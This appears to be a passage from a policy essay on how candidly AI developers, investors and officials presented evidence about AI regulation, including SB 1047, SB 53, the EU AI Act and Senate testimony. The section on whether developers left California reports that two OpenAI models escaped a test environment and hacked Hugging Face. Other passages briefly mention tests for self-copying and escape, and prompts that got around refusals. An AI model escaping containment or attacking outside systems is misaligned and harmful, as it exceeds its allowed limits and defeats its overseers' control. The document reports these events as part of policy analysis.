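*Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports another experiment, in which senders revealed more unfavourable information when they could disclose two attributes instead of one. They expected receivers to become suspicious if they disclosed one attribute and left out the other, but receivers did not become more suspicious. If officials react the same way, a developer that publishes good results on cyberattacks and nothing on biological weapons may lose less credibility than it should.

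### Rival advocates

An official who isn't sceptical enough may still learn the truth from someone with an interest in exposing it. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when competition between advocates reveals the truth. One advocate may be enough if the decision maker is sophisticated and well informed. Otherwise, adding a second doesn't generally solve the problem, but it can help when the advocates' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, summarise the central result: advocates reveal all the information if, whatever the truth is, at least one of them wants the decision maker to know it.

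The advocate must also be able to prove what was left out. A safety campaigner at the hearing would want to tell the senator about Northmere's four alarms, but only Northmere has the results. Before the model's release, a critic may have only a suspicion. After release, outside researchers can run their own tests, and a critic can then supply some of the scepticism the senator would otherwise need.

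Rival companies may not supply the missing information either. In an example from Gentzkow and Kamenica, two drug companies each decide whether to reveal how well their drug works. Each drug has a 20% chance of being highly effective for a given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well for them. If neither company reveals its information, each sells to 25% of patients. If both do, each sells to 34%. But if only one does, its share falls to 20% and its rival's rises to 40%, because patients who learn that company's drug won't work for them switch to the rival's. Each company therefore does better by staying silent, whatever the other does, and patients learn nothing. If the two companies coordinated, they would reveal everything.

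The result reverses if each company can also reveal how well its rival's drug works. AI developers are somewhere between these cases because they can test one another's released models but cannot see one another's unreleased models or internal records. A developer may also hesitate to raise a problem with a competitor's model if its own has the same fault.

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that adding advocates can leave the listener worse off when verifiable information is costly to disclose, because each advocate may reveal less if it expects others to reveal more. Officials can instead gather information themselves. Swank (2000), in *Seeking Information*, argued that neither reputation nor penalties for lying always makes interested parties truthful, and that policymakers can set up a public agency whose preferences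 they can influence. An agency that tested Northmere's model itself would not have to guess how many results the company had left out.

### Evidence in comments to federal agencies

Comment letters let researchers study on a larger scale what evidence organisations give officials. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 federal dockets about AI. A docket is the file in which an agency collects responses to a proposed rule or a request for information. The paper examined whether companies were using an advantage in technical information to dominate the process, as some scholars of regulation had feared.

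The researchers began with 13,698 comments and removed those shorter than two pages, near-identical letters from mass campaigns, and supplementary attachments. They used a language model to extract the citations and checked its accuracy against 101 comments they had marked up by hand. They sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. Their statistical comparison controlled for comment length and for differences between organisations and between dockets.

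Businesses cited less than every other group except individuals. The table gives each group's citation rate relative to businesses, for comments of equal length. An asterisk marks a figure that is not reliably distinguishable from the business rate.

| Type of commenter | All citations | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| University | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.2* |
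| Civil society organisation | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Government body | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8* |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 | 1.1* | 3.3 |
| Individual | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

A business comment of typical length had about four citations, most of them to websites. Trade associations cited the law more than three times as often as individual businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies may leave the legal case to the associations that represent them.

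The researchers also looked at how often commenters cited their own organisation's work. About half of businesses' comments contained at least one self-citation, but no group differed reliably from any other once the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons. They had expected businesses to cite themselves most, because an earlier study of food companies' submissions on public health had found that pattern. Of the 779 commenters in this part of the study, 38 (5%) made 55% of all the self-citations. Thirteen were civil society organisations, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations or coalitions.

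Of the research articles that universities cited, 40% were their own, compared with 16% for businesses. But when businesses cited their own research, 64% of the citations were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities. The claim in the paper's discussion that businesses "most often refer to their own research" is hard to reconcile with these figures.

Tran and colleagues interpret the results using a distinction from the political scientist Roger Pielke. An **issue advocate** supports a particular policy and offers evidence that narrows the choices. An **honest broker** offers evidence from different viewpoints, which widens the choices. The paper classes businesses as issue advocates and civil society organisations as honest brokers, because the civil society organisations cited more of every kind of source.

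This goes further than the data allow because the researchers, as they acknowledge, did not record which policies a comment supported or how it used each citation. A campaign group could cite fifty sources that all favour the same policy, while a company could cite three that disagree with one another. The researchers also found that a few organisations account for most self-citation, which suggests that an organisation's role may depend more on its own habits than on its sector.

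Pielke's distinction also differs from the one between candid and misleading statements. Northmere would be an issue advocate if it argued only against the bill, but it could still be candid about all ten tests.

The findings apply to AI developers only indirectly. The study's "business" category covers every kind of company that commented, with no separate figure for frontier developers. Its criticism that businesses cite little evidence while calling for evidence-based policy may therefore be too harsh for some companies and too mild for others. The website category is also broad, mixing news stories and company blog posts with technical reports. The text describes 40 dockets, but one of the main statistical models lists only 26.

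The study measures citations, so it cannot show what a commenter knew and left out. A developer's most important evidence may be unpublished test results that nobody else could cite. If Northmere filed a letter with a long list of published research and a sentence about its six clean tests, the letter would look unusually well documented for one from a business.

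## Facts, forecasts and opinions in letters on California's AI bills

To judge whether a comment letter is candid, a reader has to assess each claim separately. Readers can do this with several letters on SB 1047, the AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, because their full texts are public and later events bear on some of their predictions.

### Four kinds of claim

A comment letter may make claims about the bill's text, about the technology or the company, about the future, or about what ought to happen. The table gives an example of each from a letter that Northmere might write against a bill on outside testing.

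| Kind of claim | Northmere's example | What candor requires |
|---|---|---|
| The bill's text | "We would have to submit every new model for outside testing." | An accurate account of the latest version, including any exception that matters |
| The technology or the company | "Our own tests already catch these dangers." | The relevant results, including the 30 disguised requests that worked |
| A forecast | "Developers will leave the state if this passes." | A prediction the company believes, with its reasons, its confidence and its own plans |
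| A value judgement | "Congress should set these rules, not the states." | The company's real view, and any interest it has in the outcome |

Legislators can check a claim about a bill's text by reading it, although many will rely on someone's summary. The wording also changes as the bill moves through the legislature, so a claim that was right in June may be wrong by August. Facts about a company are much harder to check, and omitting them can do the most damage.

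A forecast is a lie if the writer never believed it, not just because it turns out wrong. Developers also have private information relevant to their forecasts. For example, a company that predicts businesses will leave California should know whether it plans to leave.

Value judgements leave the most room for honest disagreement, but a company can still misstate its reasons. If Northmere objects to a bill because it is a state law, but would fight the same bill in Congress, its objection is not candid. Some words also combine an opinion with a factual claim or forecast. Whether a bill is "burdensome", for example, depends on costs that the company can estimate and the legislator cannot.

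### OpenAI and Anthropic on SB 1047

On 21 August 2024, shortly after an Assembly committee amended the bill, OpenAI (2024) wrote to its author, Senator Scott Wiener, to oppose it. OpenAI's main argument was a value judgement that the federal government should handle risks to national security, such as AI that helps someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI described the bill only briefly, noting that state bodies would enforce the required safety plans. It gave almost no facts about itself, and did not estimate the cost of compliance or explain how far its existing safety tests would satisfy the bill.

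OpenAI incorrectly wrote in its letter that it had "signed on to" President Biden's executive order on AI, which it described as including voluntary commitments. Earlier in the letter, it had correctly treated the order and the commitments as separate. Companies made the commitments in July 2023, and the White House issued the order later. The mistake made OpenAI's support for federal rules look a little more formal than it was, but it probably did not affect anyone's decision.

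Senator Scott Wiener replied the same day in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024) that OpenAI "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". This was a slight exaggeration, since OpenAI had objected to state enforcement, but it had not identified any duty in the bill that it would be unable to carry out. Wiener went too far when he took this silence as an apparent admission that the core provisions were "reasonable and implementable", because opposing a bill on one ground does not mean conceding the rest.

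Because of this silence, legislators still didn't know how much the bill would add to OpenAI's existing work. According to Wiener, OpenAI had repeatedly committed to the kind of safety evaluation that the bill required. If the bill would have added little, that was a material fact against OpenAI's position, and if it would have added a great deal, OpenAI had good reason to give the details.

Anthropic (2024) had written to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July, before the amendments. It did not support the bill as it stood, but promised to support it if the legislature made all the changes Anthropic proposed. Anthropic wanted the state to penalise companies mainly after a catastrophe, and beforehand only for failures such as not publishing a safety plan or misrepresenting it. It also asked the legislature to drop a proposed new regulator, narrow the protections for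 whistleblowers and extend the deadline for reporting safety incidents from 72 hours to 15 days.

In its July letter, Anthropic reported that it had applied its own safety policy to two major product launches and found the burden reasonable, which helped the bill's supporters. It also reported finding many ambiguities when it first used the policy, even though its leaders had spent months drafting it, and this supported its own argument against detailed rules.

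In a second letter, also sent on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this. It judged the cost of compliance manageable for companies like itself and listed its remaining objections. A governor could learn more about what the bill would require of a developer from this letter than from OpenAI's.

Anthropic's letters had weaknesses too. The company told Newsom that its work with experts on biological and cyber threats showed a trend towards serious misuse, perhaps within one to three years, but it gave no results he could examine. It also didn't discuss its commercial interest in a law that would make competitors adopt safety plans like the one it already had. Anthropic was open about its uncertainty, but careful hedging can also make a writer's claims hard to prove wrong.

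The two companies agreed on the central value judgement in OpenAI's letter. Anthropic thought that, in theory, the federal government might handle these risks best, and Wiener agreed that Congress should ideally act, but both doubted that it would do so in time. The dispute was therefore largely about what Congress would do, and OpenAI made no forecast about that. OpenAI named three federal bills that it supported, which it said would back a federal safety institute, widen access to research computing and pay for AI education. None of these would replace a duty to test a model before releasing it. More than two years later, Congress still has not passed a general law on frontier AI.

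The next day, former OpenAI employees Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) made a harsher version of this argument in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*. They told Newsom and legislative leaders that the federal efforts were no substitute for SB 1047, "and OpenAI knows as much". They contrasted OpenAI's opposition to the bill with Altman's earlier calls for regulation. They also alleged that the company had released GPT-4 early in India, in violation of its own safety procedures, and had claimed to have strict security controls despite a major breach.

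Those allegations concern the kind of fact legislators rarely hear from a company itself. The claim about what OpenAI "knows" is weaker, because the company's leaders may have sincerely expected more from Congress than the two men did. LAist's *Why Silicon Valley wants to kill this AI bill* includes OpenAI's replies to reporters who had asked about Kokotajlo's criticisms earlier that month. The company said that its policy protected employees' right to raise issues and that it had removed terms stopping departing staff from criticising it.

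OpenAI also cited opposition from members of Congress, who had urged Newsom on 15 August to veto the bill if it passed in its current form. In a follow-up letter of 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the bill had since been substantially amended in committee, but still saw serious problems with it. OpenAI left out the follow-up when it wrote on 21 August. The members had not changed sides, so the omission is a minor case of selective emphasis.

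The members' original letter also claimed that the bill would require developers to follow federal testing guidance that did not yet exist. *Setting the Record Straight*, a rebuttal on a website supporting the bill, replied that the bill did not require this and that the guidance had come out in July. OpenAI did not repeat the claim, but it relied on the authority of the members who had made it.

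### Google, Meta and the state of safety testing

Google and Meta also wrote against the bill. According to LAist, Google warned that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. This claim is partly a forecast and partly a comparison. To support it, Google would need to compare the bill with other jurisdictions' rules, including the EU's AI Act, which covers many more uses of AI.

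In a June 2024 letter, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, told Wiener that there were "no existing benchmarks" for the kinds of safety testing proposed in the bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. If a benchmark means a test that the whole industry accepts, Sherman was probably right. But developers were already running their own safety tests, as Anthropic's letter the following month confirmed, and a legislator might have taken Sherman to mean that no tests existed. His next sentence reduced that risk by explaining that companies and governments were still working out which benchmarks to use.

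Meta also argued that the bill would discourage developers from releasing open-source models, which others are free to download and adapt. Meta had a stake in this, since people had downloaded its Llama models more than 300 million times. A candid warning would have to include what Meta planned to do with Llama if the bill passed.

In *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), the technology trade association NetChoice and its allies called the harms in the bill "theoretical" because nobody had yet misused a model covered by it to cause mass casualties. The absence of past disasters was a material fact, but it was weak evidence about models more capable than any then in use. The coalition also quoted a study's conclusion that language models pose "no existential threat to humanity". SB 1047 covered much smaller harms, including damage of $500 million, so a reader could accept that conclusion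 and still support the bill.

Meta, Microsoft and Google said little in their lengthy letters about the bill's whistleblower protections, LAist found, and Google declined to comment on them. Legislators therefore could not tell whether the three companies accepted the protections or preferred not to attack them in public, whereas Anthropic had put its objections in writing.

### Could developers go to jail?

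The most disputed claim about the bill's text came from startup investors. In June 2024 Y Combinator, the startup incubator that Altman once ran, circulated a letter signed by more than 130 founders, which warned that the bill's perjury penalty meant developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Geek News Central (2024) reproduced the surrounding passage, which argues that people who misuse a model should bear the responsibility, not the developer. A reader of that passage would naturally think the penalty punished developers for what users did.

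The bill at that stage would have required developers of the largest models to send the state a certificate, signed under penalty of perjury. In it, they would have had to describe the "nature and magnitude" of the critical harms the model might reasonably cause and assess the risk that their safety plan would fail to prevent those harms.

Wiener (2024) replied on 1 July that the jail claim was "categorically false" and irresponsible. He pointed out that perjury requires a deliberate lie, so an honest mistake or a wrong prediction about a model would not count. This is a good answer, because a developer could not have deliberately hidden a misuse it failed to anticipate.

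The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had made a narrower claim, warning on its website that "misrepresenting a model's capabilities" to the proposed regulator could put a developer in jail. That is accurate if the misrepresentation is deliberate. The firm had also said publicly that the bill would impose criminal liability in some cases. Wiener called that statement misleading because the liability was limited to people who lied to the government.

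In its 2 August reply, a16z (2024) largely accepted Wiener's account of perjury but argued that the certificate would still frighten honest people. It said executives would have to decide which risks to include and how to describe them, and might fear prosecution for leaving out an unlikely disaster. Their lawyers would then tell them to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates less useful.

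This objection to the clause is reasonable, and Y Combinator could have made it without the jail claim. It applies most strongly to an executive who signs an unqualified assurance without knowing whether it is true, but an executive could reduce the risk by stating how uncertain the assessment was. A law under which a prosecutor might mistake an honest judgement for a lie is also quite different from one that punishes failure to foresee misuse.

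Another a16z claim is harder to defend. Lovely reports in *Lies and deception* that the firm said developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly be used" for the dangers the bill listed. The bill required "reasonable assurance" and specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty. The firm did not respond to a request for comment on the article.

Wiener was also imprecise when he told the investors that the bill did not apply to startups. The bill set a $100 million threshold with no exemption for startups, so a well-funded one could have crossed it. But a16z overstated its case when it claimed that even early-stage startups routinely spent that much on training. As evidence, it cited the total sums that startups had raised rather than the cost of training one model. Anthropic's statement that the bill would "largely" exempt smaller players was more accurate than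 either claim.

Brice (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*, reported that the legislature in August replaced the criminal penalty for lying to the government with a civil one and dropped the plan for a new regulator. The change does not show that the jail claim was right, because Anthropic had asked for the same amendment in July, arguing that criminal penalties and terms like "perjury" were not essential to the bill's aims. It is unclear which argument persuaded legislators, and the alarm among founders may have helped.

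### The "black box" claim

Large AI models are often called black boxes because even their developers cannot fully trace how they arrive at an answer. In written evidence to a House of Lords inquiry, a16z acknowledged that advocates of safety rules often raised this problem, but falsely claimed that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". The firm had made the same claim in an open letter to President Biden in November 2023, with more than a dozen co-signatories.

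Researchers who study the inner workings of AI models rejected the letter's statement at once. Neel Nanda, who leads such work at Google DeepMind, thought almost any machine learning researcher should have known it was false. One signatory, the programmer John Carmack, admitted that he "hadn't proofread" the letter and that the statement was "clearly incorrect". These responses appear in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book warning against building superhuman AI.

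The same page reports that Martin Casado, an a16z partner, made the claim at a Senate forum and later conceded, when pressed, that it was untrue. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), he had complained to the Senate's AI Insight Forum that people who predict catastrophe offer "minimal or no data".

The claim was material because, if anyone could read a model's reasoning, regulators could look for dangerous behaviour directly and would have less need for precautionary rules. It is harder to tell whether the claim was a lie. Carmack's explanation suggests he was careless, and Casado's later admission does not establish what he believed when he made the claim. The Lords are unlikely to have expected a firm with investments in nearly 100 AI developers to be so mistaken about a basic fact of the field.

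Candor would also have required correcting the statement with the officials who received it. Casado's concession was public, but a peer on the committee had no particular reason to see it. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, there was no known attempt by a16z or the signatories to correct the record with either government. Outsiders could at least refute this false claim, because it was about published science.

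### Did developers leave California?

In its 2024 letter, OpenAI predicted that SB 1047 would slow innovation and "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". Nobody can test this prediction directly because Newsom vetoed the bill. The closest available test is SB 53, the milder law he signed a year later.

OpenAI itself has stayed in California. Eleven months after Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI (2026) used San Francisco letterhead to write to him about another bill. That is some evidence against an exodus of companies, but it does not show how many engineers moved or where new startups opened. SB 53, which relies mostly on disclosure, might also drive away fewer people than SB 1047 would have. OpenAI's prediction gave no number or date, so even a full record of departures might not have settled whether it was right.

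The evidence available in 2024 was mixed. OpenAI quoted Zoe Lofgren, a California congresswoman, on the "real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release models in the state. Her letter, published by House Science Committee Democrats, cited Meta's decision to withhold some advanced models from Europe. That example supports the fear that Californians would lose access to products, but not that engineers would move. OpenAI left out the example and made a plain prediction where Lofgren had described a risk.

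Wiener countered that technology companies had predicted an exodus over California's 2018 privacy law, and that it never came. Saunders and Kokotajlo added that OpenAI had made similar threats over the EU's AI Act without carrying them out. In reply to Wiener, a16z pointed to Tesla and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which had moved their headquarters out of California, and to a fall in technology jobs in San Francisco and San Jose between 2022 and 2023. But it did not separate the effect of regulation from the effects of housing costs or industry-wide layoffs.

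The two sides also disagreed about whether a developer could avoid the bill by leaving California. Wiener said it could not, because the bill covered any developer doing business in the state, wherever it had its headquarters. The investors found no such condition in the text and argued that moving would be enough. Wiener could have settled the dispute by quoting a clause that supported his reading, but he quoted none.

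A candid version of OpenAI's paragraph would have covered these points. It might have read as follows, with brackets around facts that only OpenAI could supply:

> SB 1047 could lead some engineers and founders to leave California, but we cannot say how many. OpenAI [has / has no] plans to move staff or withhold models if the bill passes. We already do [some / most] of the testing it requires, and expect the rest to cost about [amount]. Senator Wiener believes the bill would still cover a company that left the state, although others dispute this. Similar warnings about the 2018 privacy law did not come true, but Meta has recently kept some models out of Europe.

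OpenAI could have followed this with the same request for a federal law. Newsom would have learned how much weight to give the warning and whether OpenAI was describing its own intentions or guessing at other people's.

Anthropic's forecasts have held up better so far. It told Newsom in 2024 that AI could develop powerful capabilities for cyberattacks in as little as one to three years. Less than two years later, in July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The incident demonstrated the capability, although it was an accident rather than the deliberate misuse that Anthropic had mainly warned about. But Anthropic had hedged its forecast with "potentially", so slower progress would not have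 proved it wrong.

### OpenAI's later positions

In August 2025, while the legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI (2025) asked Newsom to have California treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had a safety agreement with a federal agency, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The company disclosed that it had made both commitments itself, so Newsom could see that the proposal would benefit OpenAI.

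Newsom would have needed other facts to judge the exchange. A company can sign a code without following it, and may be free to leave a voluntary agreement. In its published summary of the letter, OpenAI did not discuss whether it could withdraw from either arrangement or how California would learn of a breach. It also described itself as "a nonprofit", which was true of the parent organisation but left out the for-profit business the parent controlled. Newsom surely knew about that business, so the omission is unlikely to have misled him.

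OpenAI again warned that regulation could make California fall behind, and urged the state to spare small developers costs that large firms could absorb. SB 53 as signed places its main duties on companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill that September. The company still preferred federal rules, but argued that AI would keep advancing before Washington reached agreement.

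A year later, in August 2026, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. It proposed requiring developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen their security throughout development. It acknowledged that its own new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". By disclosing this, OpenAI usefully told officials that the rules it wanted would be expensive.

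Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could create a "moat" shielding OpenAI from smaller competitors, but he also thought the rules' protections might be necessary. The revenue threshold limits OpenAI's advantage for now, but that advantage would grow if the state later extended the rules to smaller companies.

A company can change its position and still be candid. The Hugging Face attack gave OpenAI a good reason to take the risks of unreleased models more seriously. But officials would need to know whether OpenAI still believes a federal agreement should excuse a company from state rules, because the answer affects how much its new proposal would bind it.

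A company can also leave out material facts when it supports a bill. In its August 2026 letter, OpenAI backed SB 1119, a bill on children's use of companion chatbots. It told Newsom that nearly nine in ten teenage ChatGPT users turn to it in a given week for "learning, information, skill-building, or productivity". Those categories are so broad that they could include almost any question. The figure also doesn't rule out that many of the same teenagers use ChatGPT for companionship or talk to it about self-harm. Those uses were closer to the bill's subject, but OpenAI gave no figures for them. It added that later study could "improve key provisions" of the bill, but did not identify them.

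## Gaps between public support for regulation and private lobbying

Many AI developers say publicly that governments should regulate AI, and critics often accuse them of hypocrisy when they oppose a particular bill. The accusation is sometimes fair, but a developer can favor regulation in general and oppose a specific bill without contradicting itself.

Two positions on the same rule are **inconsistent** if one speaker cannot hold both at once. A company that says "governments should regulate AI" has committed itself only to supporting some rule. It can oppose a given bill without contradicting itself, just as a driver who believes in speed limits can oppose a limit of ten miles an hour on a motorway. The company does contradict itself if its public statement is specific enough to cover the bill it opposes. If Northmere tells reporters that outside laboratories should test every powerful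 model before release, and in the same week asks the senator to delete that requirement, its positions are inconsistent.

Inconsistency is also different from a lack of candor. Northmere would be candid if it told the senator that it had changed its mind since the interview. It could also oppose outside testing to every audience for years and still lack candor, by hiding the 30 disguised requests that worked. Inconsistency matters to officials mostly because someone who has heard only one version may be relying on a view the company does not hold.

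### Four gaps

Complaints about developers' lobbying usually concern one of four gaps. Each can have an innocent explanation, and in each case some fact would rule that explanation out.

| Gap between | Innocent explanation | Fact that would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| General and specific positions | The company wants rules but thinks this bill is a bad one | The bill does what the company said it wanted, and the company can name no version it would accept |
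| Audiences | The company was discussing different drafts, products or dates | It took opposite sides on the same provision in the same period |
| A company and its proxy group | The group has other backers and makes its own decisions | The company paid for, directed or approved the message |
| One year and the next | New evidence or new circumstances changed the company's mind | The company still holds the old view in private, or adopted the new one before the events it cites |

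Most of the facts in the last column are in emails, payment records and the memories of staff, so outsiders can show that a gap exists much more often than they can show why. People within a large company also disagree, and a policy team in Brussels may not know what the chief executive said on a podcast. That might excuse the staff, but an official still needs to know what the company wants.

### OpenAI and the EU's AI Act

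In May and June 2023, Altman toured world capitals calling for global regulation of AI. During the tour, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reported on documents that TIME had obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests.

Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. According to the Commission's record, they worried that the AI Act would class general-purpose systems as "high risk", which would bring strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. That September, OpenAI argued in a seven-page white paper sent to officials that GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, was not high-risk "by itself", although people could put it to high-risk uses.

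OpenAI also asked lawmakers to drop a proposed amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if its output could pass for a person's work, and to rely instead on the Act's separate rule on labelling AI-generated content. It sought exemptions for some uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions for a human to select from. It also wanted developers to be able to update a model quickly for safety reasons without waiting for officials to reassess it.

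The version of the Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and no longer suggested that general-purpose systems were inherently high-risk. Instead, it gave developers of the most powerful models a shorter list of duties. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for a lighter burden on large developers, and the documents do not show how much OpenAI's paper contributed.

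OpenAI told TIME that it had written the paper at policymakers' request, that the draft had "evolved substantially" since then, and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. The dates partly support this reply. OpenAI sent the paper two months before it released ChatGPT and eight months before Altman's tour, so the paper is not evidence that the company told officials one thing and the public another in the same period. Altman also did not hide his objections in 2023. He told reporters in London that he had "a lot" of criticisms of the Act and that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply, a warning he soon withdrew.

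Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, made the better criticism that OpenAI boasted to officials about its safety measures but resisted when they proposed making such measures a legal minimum. A company can have a good reason to resist, because a practice that works this year may make a bad law next year. But it should then say which of its practices it would accept as binding. A Commission source told Perrigo that at the June 2022 meeting OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". The white paper only partly described good regulation, since most of it concerned what the Act should leave out. OpenAI later signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which suggests that it could accept some version of such a minimum.

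The clearest candor problem in the documents concerns OpenAI's description of its safeguards rather than its position on the Act. According to the Commission's record, OpenAI told officials at a meeting on 31 March 2023 that developers could adjust a model's instructions so that it refused to explain how to make dangerous substances. Researchers had already shown that carefully worded prompts could get around such refusals in ChatGPT. If the record is complete, OpenAI's account was a half-truth much like Northmere's answer about its 200 plainly worded requests. But minutes often leave things out, and OpenAI may have mentioned the weakness.

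### Licensing in 2023 and 2025

At his first Senate hearing, in May 2023, Altman proposed licensing the most powerful models. Two years later he told another committee that requiring government approval in advance would be "disastrous". Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst quoted in thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, compared the two statements and asked what had changed. The transcripts show that Altman changed his position, but by less than the two quotations suggest.

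Sam Altman backed licensing in several exchanges in 2023, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record. In his opening statement, he suggested "licensing and testing requirements for development and release" of models above a capability threshold. Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether an agency should be able to put a developer out of business by taking away its licence, and Altman said it clearly should. He told Senator Kennedy that a model should have to pass specific tests before release, such as one for whether it could copy itself and escape into the wild. He also wanted independent experts to audit the results.

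When Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that licensing could work for such a varied technology, Altman said the proposal was for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he thought might take a long time, and "not for what these models are capable of today". Altman (2025), in *Testimony of Sam Altman*, called AGI a "weakly defined term" for systems that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields.

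Altman made the 2025 remark in response to a question from Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the hearing. After criticising the EU and SB 1047, Cruz asked how harmful it would be for America to follow the EU and create a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI. Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous." He added that developers needed computing power, data and room for research, and that he was nervous about governments setting standards too early.

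Lima-Strong, who published a transcript of the hearing, summarised Altman's answer to Cruz as opposition to "proposals requiring AI developers to vet their systems" before release. But Altman opposed prior approval, under which a government agency decides whether a model can be released. A developer that vets a model runs the tests and makes that decision itself. Altman did not tell Cruz that developers should stop testing, or that the law should never require them to test.

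Cruz's premise was also doubtful. The AI Act does not make developers wait for a regulator's permission to release a general-purpose model. Altman did not correct him, and later in the hearing told Senator Eric Schmitt that OpenAI's new products reached Europe late because of a "long process before a model can go out". The Act's duties on general-purpose models did not apply until that August, so Altman may have been thinking of other European laws. A senator who knew only this exchange could have misunderstood what the EU requires.

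Even so, the two positions partly conflict, because a licence that a developer must hold before releasing a model is a form of prior approval. Altman could have reconciled them by telling Cruz that he objected to approval for every model, or to a slow process, and still favoured licences for systems close to AGI, but he did not. The limit he gave Hirono is also harder to rely on, because models were much more capable by 2025. At the 2025 hearing, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 119-143*, he told Senator John Fetterman that AI tools would start helping to create their successors, and that people should approach this with "humility and some caution".

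Altman also changed his position on standards. In 2023 he told Kennedy that he would create safety standards focused on dangerous capabilities. In 2025 Senator Maria Cantwell asked four industry witnesses whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to support AI standards. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." The other three said yes, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025). Altman told Senator Ben Ray Luján that the industry should work out the standards first, because a bad standard could set the technology back.

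When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said that it was not and that "some policy is good". But he added that as he had learned more about how the world works, he had become more afraid that regulation could go too far. He was honest that his view had shifted but very vague about why, since he named no event, law or evidence that a senator could examine. One guess in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* is that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with a changed political mood. His answer to Schatz does not rule that out, and neither Schatz nor Cruz reminded him of what he had proposed in 2023.

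At the 2025 hearing, Senator Gary Peters recalled that Altman had told him in a private meeting the year before that AI could eliminate upwards of 70% of jobs. Altman neither repeated nor disputed the figure. He replied that some jobs would go and others would appear, and that nobody knew how fast, although it "could be pretty fast". If Peters remembered correctly, Altman's private estimate was more alarming than his public testimony. Critics of lobbying tend to expect the opposite, with companies raising alarms in public and playing them down in private.

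### Loan guarantees and data centres

A dispute about public money in late 2025 depended on the difference between a loan guarantee and a tax credit. With a loan guarantee, the government promises to repay a lender if the borrower cannot. A tax credit reduces a company's tax bill, whether or not the company can repay its loans.

On 27 October, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), sent the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy proposals for expanding America's energy supply and industry. He asked the office to work with Congress to extend a tax credit for chip factories to other kinds of project, including AI data centres. In a separate paragraph, he proposed "grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans, or loan guarantees" for manufacturers, to help them compete with China in materials such as copper and electrical steel and to shorten waits for grid equipment.

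Nine days later OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a business conference that the federal government could provide a "backstop" or guarantee to help finance the AI build-out. The interviewer asked if she meant a federal backstop for investment in chips, and she said, "Exactly." After fierce criticism she withdrew the remark and said she had explained her point badly, according to SpaceDaily.

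The next day, Altman posted a statement saying, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers," and that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn't Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). TipRanks reported that he said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees only for building chip factories in the United States, for which it and other companies had responded to a government request.

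Critics including Gary Marcus, who had testified beside Altman in 2023, soon found Lehane's letter. The Decoder's *OpenAI faces questions over calls for government support* (2025) reported their complaint that it appeared to contradict Altman's claim that OpenAI was not seeking "subsidies or government guarantees". But Altman's sentence had mentioned only guarantees, and Lehane had requested them for manufacturers rather than for OpenAI's data centres. Senator Elizabeth Warren made a similar mistake in a November letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website, where she wrote that OpenAI had sought loan guarantees that could support its "risky investments in commercial data centers". Lehane's letter does not ask for that, although data centres would benefit if suppliers could deliver equipment sooner.

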